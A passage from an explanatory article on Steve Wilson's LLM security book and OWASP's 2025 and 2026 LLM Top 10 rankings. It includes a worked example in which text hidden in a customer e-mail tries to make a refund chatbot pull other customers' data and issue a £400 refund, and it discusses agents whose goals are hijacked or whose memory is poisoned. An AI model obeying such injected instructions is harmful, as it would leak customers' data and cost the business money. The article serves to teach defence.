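| Model to refund system | A proposed refund | Code checks the order, amount and card; an employee approves |
| Model to customer | The reply | Filter for personal data and links |
| Supplier to application | The model and its updates | Record the version and repeat the tests after each change |

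Suppose the scan misses the hidden text and the model follows all of its instructions. The model requests data on the last ten customers, but the code in front of the database returns only this customer's orders. (The shop makes customers log in first, since anyone can forge a sender's address.) The model then proposes a refund of £400 to the new card. The customer paid £40 with another card, so the refund code rejects the proposal and alerts the security team, and the shop loses nothing.

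A subtler attacker might hide text saying only that the kettle arrived broken and that the chatbot should recommend a refund. That recommendation would pass every automatic check, leaving the decision to the employee. Seeing the original e-mail and the order record helps, because the model's summary may repeat the attacker's story. The employee may still believe it, but the refund would lose the shop at most £40, which the attacker could also have got by lying convincingly to a human agent. If someone tries this with hundreds of accounts, monitoring should pick up the jump in refunds.

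### Reception

Reviewers liked the book, though few independent reviews exist. Help Net Security praised its practical approach and use of real cases, and offered no criticism. The book also won an award from Cyber Defense Magazine, according to O'Reilly's author page for Wilson.

The most useful criticism comes from Vikas Singh Yadav, a security executive. AppSec Adventures' *A CISO’s Guide to Securing LLMs* (2025) summarises his review. Yadav considered the book essential for CISOs but thought it lacked practical exercises and coverage of agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Anthropic released the protocol two months after the book came out, so Wilson could hardly have covered it. The lack of exercises is a fairer complaint, since the book is called a playbook. Wilson has since released a free set of deliberately vulnerable chatbots that let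 people switch defences on and off to see which attacks get through.

The endorsements that Exabeam (2024) published with its announcement are weaker evidence, because Ads Dawson and Sandy Dunn, who praise the book there, work with Wilson on the OWASP project.

### What still holds for agents

The central advice still holds, because developers can't rely on a model to recognise hostile instructions, and the consequences are worse when the model can act. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "LLM"*, calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" that gets worse when AIs have tools and work independently. If he is right, the checks around the model matter more for an agent than they did for a chatbot. The refund code in the example would work just as well if an agent had proposed the £400.

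The advice on human approval has held up less well. Approval works for a shop that handles a few dozen refunds a day, but a coding agent may ask for permission every minute. Wilson said in his 2025 talk that programmers get sick of these requests and switch them off. He added that attackers had begun to flood human approvers with requests, because people tire before agents do. Approval requests now need to be rare enough that someone will read them.

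Some of the advice on accuracy is also out of date. The book recommends fine-tuning (training a model further on specialist material) and prompting the model to reason step by step. By 2025 Wilson was advising most companies against fine-tuning, because it is expensive and tends to damage the model's built-in safeguards. Newer models reason step by step without being told.

The trust boundary diagram needs the most revision for agents. To draw it, the developer must know in advance what the model will connect to, as with the refund chatbot. An agent may choose its tools as it works or pass part of the job to another agent, and then a diagram from the design stage is soon incomplete. Limiting the domain is also difficult, since people buy general-purpose agents to do many things. A company can still apply both ideas by setting the agent's permissions for each task and adding a boundary for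 each new tool before the agent may use it.

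## How the 2026 list was ranked and how Wilson's advice has changed

### The 2025 list

OWASP's second edition, the 2025 list, is dated 18 November 2024 and has two new entries. One, system prompt leakage, occurs when a user extracts the standing instructions a developer gives the model. The other, vector and embedding weaknesses, affects RAG systems, which turn documents into lists of numbers to search them by meaning. If such a system stores several customers' documents together, one customer may be able to retrieve another's.

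Model theft and insecure plugin design no longer had their own entries, and misinformation replaced overreliance. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth place to second, while output handling fell from second to fifth. The order came from practitioners' judgement, as in 2023. For the third edition, published in early August 2026, OWASP checked that judgement against incidents for the first time.

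### What the project counted

Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort the records into categories. Of those records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

Wilson said this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to influence the ranking. He added that the risks had been purely theoretical when the list began. That is a slight exaggeration, because he was already citing real cases in August 2023, though there were too few to use for ranking ten risks.

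Some of these records are only loosely "incidents", because a vulnerability database lists a flaw once someone reports it, even if no attacker has used it. A similar public dataset, emmanuelgjr's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, also includes researchers' demonstrations alongside real breaches. A plain count also gives a minor leak the same weight as a disastrous one.

### Why the vote counts for three-quarters

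The project's leaders gave the practitioners' vote 75% of the weight and the incident data 25%. They explained that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered 25% enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident data differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

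In a hypothetical example of this effect, each risk gets two scores between 0 and 1, one from the vote and one from the incidents, and the final score is their weighted average. OWASP's actual calculation may be more complicated.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.75 |

For risk A, the 75/25 score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A lead in the vote counts three times as much as an equal lead in incidents. Risk A leads by 0.3 in the vote, so risk B would need to lead by more than 0.9 in incidents to overtake it, but B leads by only 0.8. B would win easily with equal weights, and would still win with any vote weight below about 73%, so a small change in the weights can reverse the order of two entries.

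Caution makes sense in the first year because the records are so mixed. Still, the weighting is itself a judgement, made by people who run a project built on expert opinion. The security writer Daniel Miessler has argued that OWASP's Top 10 lists are "art and not science", and that data and formulas hide how much the lists depend on a few experts. The 2026 edition partly answers this complaint, since its leaders state openly how much the vote counts.

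### The 2026 order

The ten categories are the same as in 2025, but eight of them changed rank. The notes on scope draw on Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a detailed account by a company that sells application security tools.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and an agent's memory |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Vote and incidents agree |
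| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Vote and incidents both support the rise |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Now includes misplaced trust in model files |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Now includes tampering through fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Emphasises costs that an attacker can run up cheaply |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Far higher in the incidents than in the vote |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Formerly system prompt leakage; now includes tool descriptions and retrieved policy text |
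| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Same scope |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Now includes terminals and programs that open links automatically |

Excessive agency rose because companies have given models more to do. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early LLM applications were simple chat interfaces, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file permissions had become the norm. Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list.

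Agents also help explain the rise of unbounded consumption. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security said that one request to an agent can set off "dozens or hundreds of operations", including calls to other services and retries of failed steps. The rate limits in Wilson's book cap the number of requests, so they do not prevent a single request from running up a large bill. Cohen recommends a budget for each user and session, a limit on the agent's steps, and a circuit breaker that stops abnormal spending.

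According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by Mend.io, another security vendor, unbounded consumption rose because of the vote, while misinformation rose because of the incident data. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest such gap on the list. Mend.io suggests that practitioners think mainly about attackers and overlook cases in which the model was wrong. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a critical flaw and files an urgent ticket, so an engineer spends three hours searching for it.

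The result is relevant to the project's 2023 argument over whether overreliance belonged on a security list. Frequent harm is a good reason to warn developers about overreliance. But the count doesn't show that every wrong answer is a security flaw, and a database of AI harms will contain many wrong answers.

Improper output handling fell in the 2026 ranking, even though the entry now covers more than before. If a chat window automatically loads an image from an address the model supplies, an attacker can get the model to put stolen data in that address, and the image request then sends the data to the attacker's server. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the others became more urgent and "not because output handling got safe".

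RockCyber, the consultancy of Wilson's co-lead Rock Lambros, advises companies to spend first where the vote and the incidents agree, rather than simply following the order of the list, and then adjust for their own exposure. That puts excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure first. RockCyber treats the vote and the incidents as independent evidence, which overstates their independence, since practitioners read about the same incidents before they vote.

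### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not be in the Top 10 if the list were ranked on incidents alone. The project calls this a "defense effect". Security teams work so hard to stop injection that few clean examples reach a public database, so the incident count understates the risk.

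Defences probably prevent some incidents. But companies were working hard to prevent data leaks long before they had LLMs, and for sensitive information disclosure the incidents match the vote, so effort alone can't explain why they differ for prompt injection. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because its supporters could take a high count as evidence that injection is dangerous and a low count as evidence that the defences work. A fair test would compare well-defended systems with poorly defended ones. Wilson's view that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them is also hard to reconcile with the idea that defences are keeping the count down.

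Incidents may also be under-reported. A company whose assistant leaks files after reading a hostile e-mail may never learn why, and if it does, it has little reason to disclose the incident. The emmanuelgjr dataset excludes any case without a public link, and OWASP's public sources must also miss cases that nobody disclosed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will help only a little. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but it covers products, not how a company deploys an agent, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems*.

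Under-reporting affects every entry, so it would lower injection's rank only if injection was missed more often than the others. It probably is, because injection is usually how an attack starts and reports tend to describe the outcome. A diagram in OWASP's 2026 document separates ways into a system from the weaknesses that amplify an attack and from the final damage. If a hostile e-mail makes an assistant leak customer records, a classifier could easily file the case under sensitive information disclosure.

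Practitioners may also overestimate the risk of prompt injection. Patel said the vote reflects what they worry about, and prompt injection is famous and easy to demonstrate. Experts outside OWASP are worried too. In April 2026, the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* described it as a serious and growing threat. But this is also expert opinion, and it doesn't show how often real attacks succeed.

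Misfiled and unreported cases probably explain more of the gap than good defences do. The data do not show that prompt injection causes the most harm today, but ranking it first is still defensible as a judgement about exposure, because almost every LLM application reads text that a stranger could have written, and injection can lead to several other risks on the list.

### From SQL injection to "death and taxes"

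Wilson told ReversingLabs in 2026 that when the list first came out, prompt injection felt comparable to SQL injection, something a careful developer could largely avoid. He said this had proved false, and that people now see prompt injection as unavoidable, like death and taxes.

Wilson's recollection exaggerates the change. In August 2023 he was already comparing prompt injection with phishing and doubting that training would fix it, and OWASP had written that there was no fool-proof way to prevent it within the model. He is now nearly certain that training won't fix it. He may have been recalling how developers in general felt.

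Others in the field agree with him. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference in June. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a security company, told ReversingLabs that the flaw is in the architecture. Instructions and data reach an LLM in the same stream, so defences make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out.

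An attack that rarely succeeds is still dangerous when attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 500 attempts it is over 99%. Better filters still help because they make attackers work harder and give the company time to notice.

### Containment

If some attacks will always succeed, developers need to limit what a successful one can do. OWASP's main advice in the 2026 document is containment, which means accepting that someone will fool the model and designing the rest of the system so that this does no serious harm.

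Mend.io describes this as a change in the job, after two years in which the industry concentrated on improving the model. For Wilson it is mostly a change in the order of priorities, since the 2023 list already advised developers to limit the model's access and his book applied zero trust to the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and identity software, said he would now spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach.

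Wilson set out his advice for agents in a September 2026 column for Unite.AI, which Constantin summarises. It has four parts:

- Give the agent read-only tools made for the task instead of general connectors. An agent that summarises e-mail has no need to send or delete it.
- Make each request under the user's own limited identity. An agent working for a junior employee then can't open the payroll.
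- Put a policy enforcement point between the model and other systems. This is ordinary software that checks every request against fixed rules.
- Require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

The last point also takes into account the approval fatigue Wilson described in 2025. Constantin reminds readers that Wilson works for a security company, but most of the advice relies on permissions that companies already know how to set.

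Containment works less well when an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. An agent allowed to read a customer's file and write to that customer can still give bad advice, so someone has to check its work as well as its access.

### Maccherone's objection

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agrees with containment in principle but thinks companies will misapply it. He told ReversingLabs that most security professionals will respond with more gates and approval steps. A team can inspect traditional software before release because it is fixed, but an agent produces its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance.

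He also argues that restrictions make agents less secure, because an agent must be free to change things if it is to find and repair faults, including gaps in its own security. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", he said, provided that it points "at the right thing". He would focus on feedback, so that a system detects a failure quickly, finds the cause and adapts to prevent a repeat.

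The containment Hayes argues for addresses the point about unpredictable behaviour, because permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. If an agent's credential doesn't include permission to delete a database, any attempt to delete it will fail every time, even if nobody foresaw the attempt. Hayes said that if a fooled agent can reach one record instead of the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a ...". He wants credentials that reach only what the agent needs, expire quickly and can be revoked.

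Maccherone has a stronger argument about repair. A company that doesn't let an agent change anything will wait longer for fixes. But a repair agent with broad permissions is also an attractive target, since an attacker who fools it can get it to make a change that gives them access to the system. Feedback also comes too late for some failures, because nobody can recall data once it has leaked.

A company can get much of what Maccherone wants by letting the agent write and test a fix on a copy of the system, while something outside the agent decides whether to install it. Pete Pickerill of Liquibase, a database software company, likewise told ReversingLabs that verification for production systems has to happen outside the model. This slows repairs somewhat, so it makes most sense where a bad repair would be expensive or permanent.

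### A separate list for agents

Wilson has since called the first list "very limited". It was aimed at developers when most of them were building chatbots. In the September 2026 announcement, he said that AI was moving from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously. OWASP had already published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

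There are two lists because an agent can fail in ways that a single answer can't. An attacker may change an agent's goal, and the agent then works towards the new goal over many steps. An agent may also store a hostile instruction from a document in its memory and follow it in later sessions. BriefGlance reports in *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* that the agentic list includes hijacked behaviour, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges.

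In the 2026 edition, OWASP distinguishes between a model that is a component of an application and a model that is an actor, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The project also accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, which it announced in September 2026. The standard extends the guidance to controls that work while an agent is running.

The two lists overlap in practice. Excessive agency is about what a model can do, yet it ranks third on the list for models as components, with a cross-reference to the agentic list. Invicti advises anyone working with agents to use both. Mend.io suggests asking of each AI component whether it can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can write to. The LLM Top 10 largely covers a refund chatbot that only proposes payments. If the shop lets the chatbot issue refunds itself and remember customers between conversations,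 the developer needs the agentic list as well.
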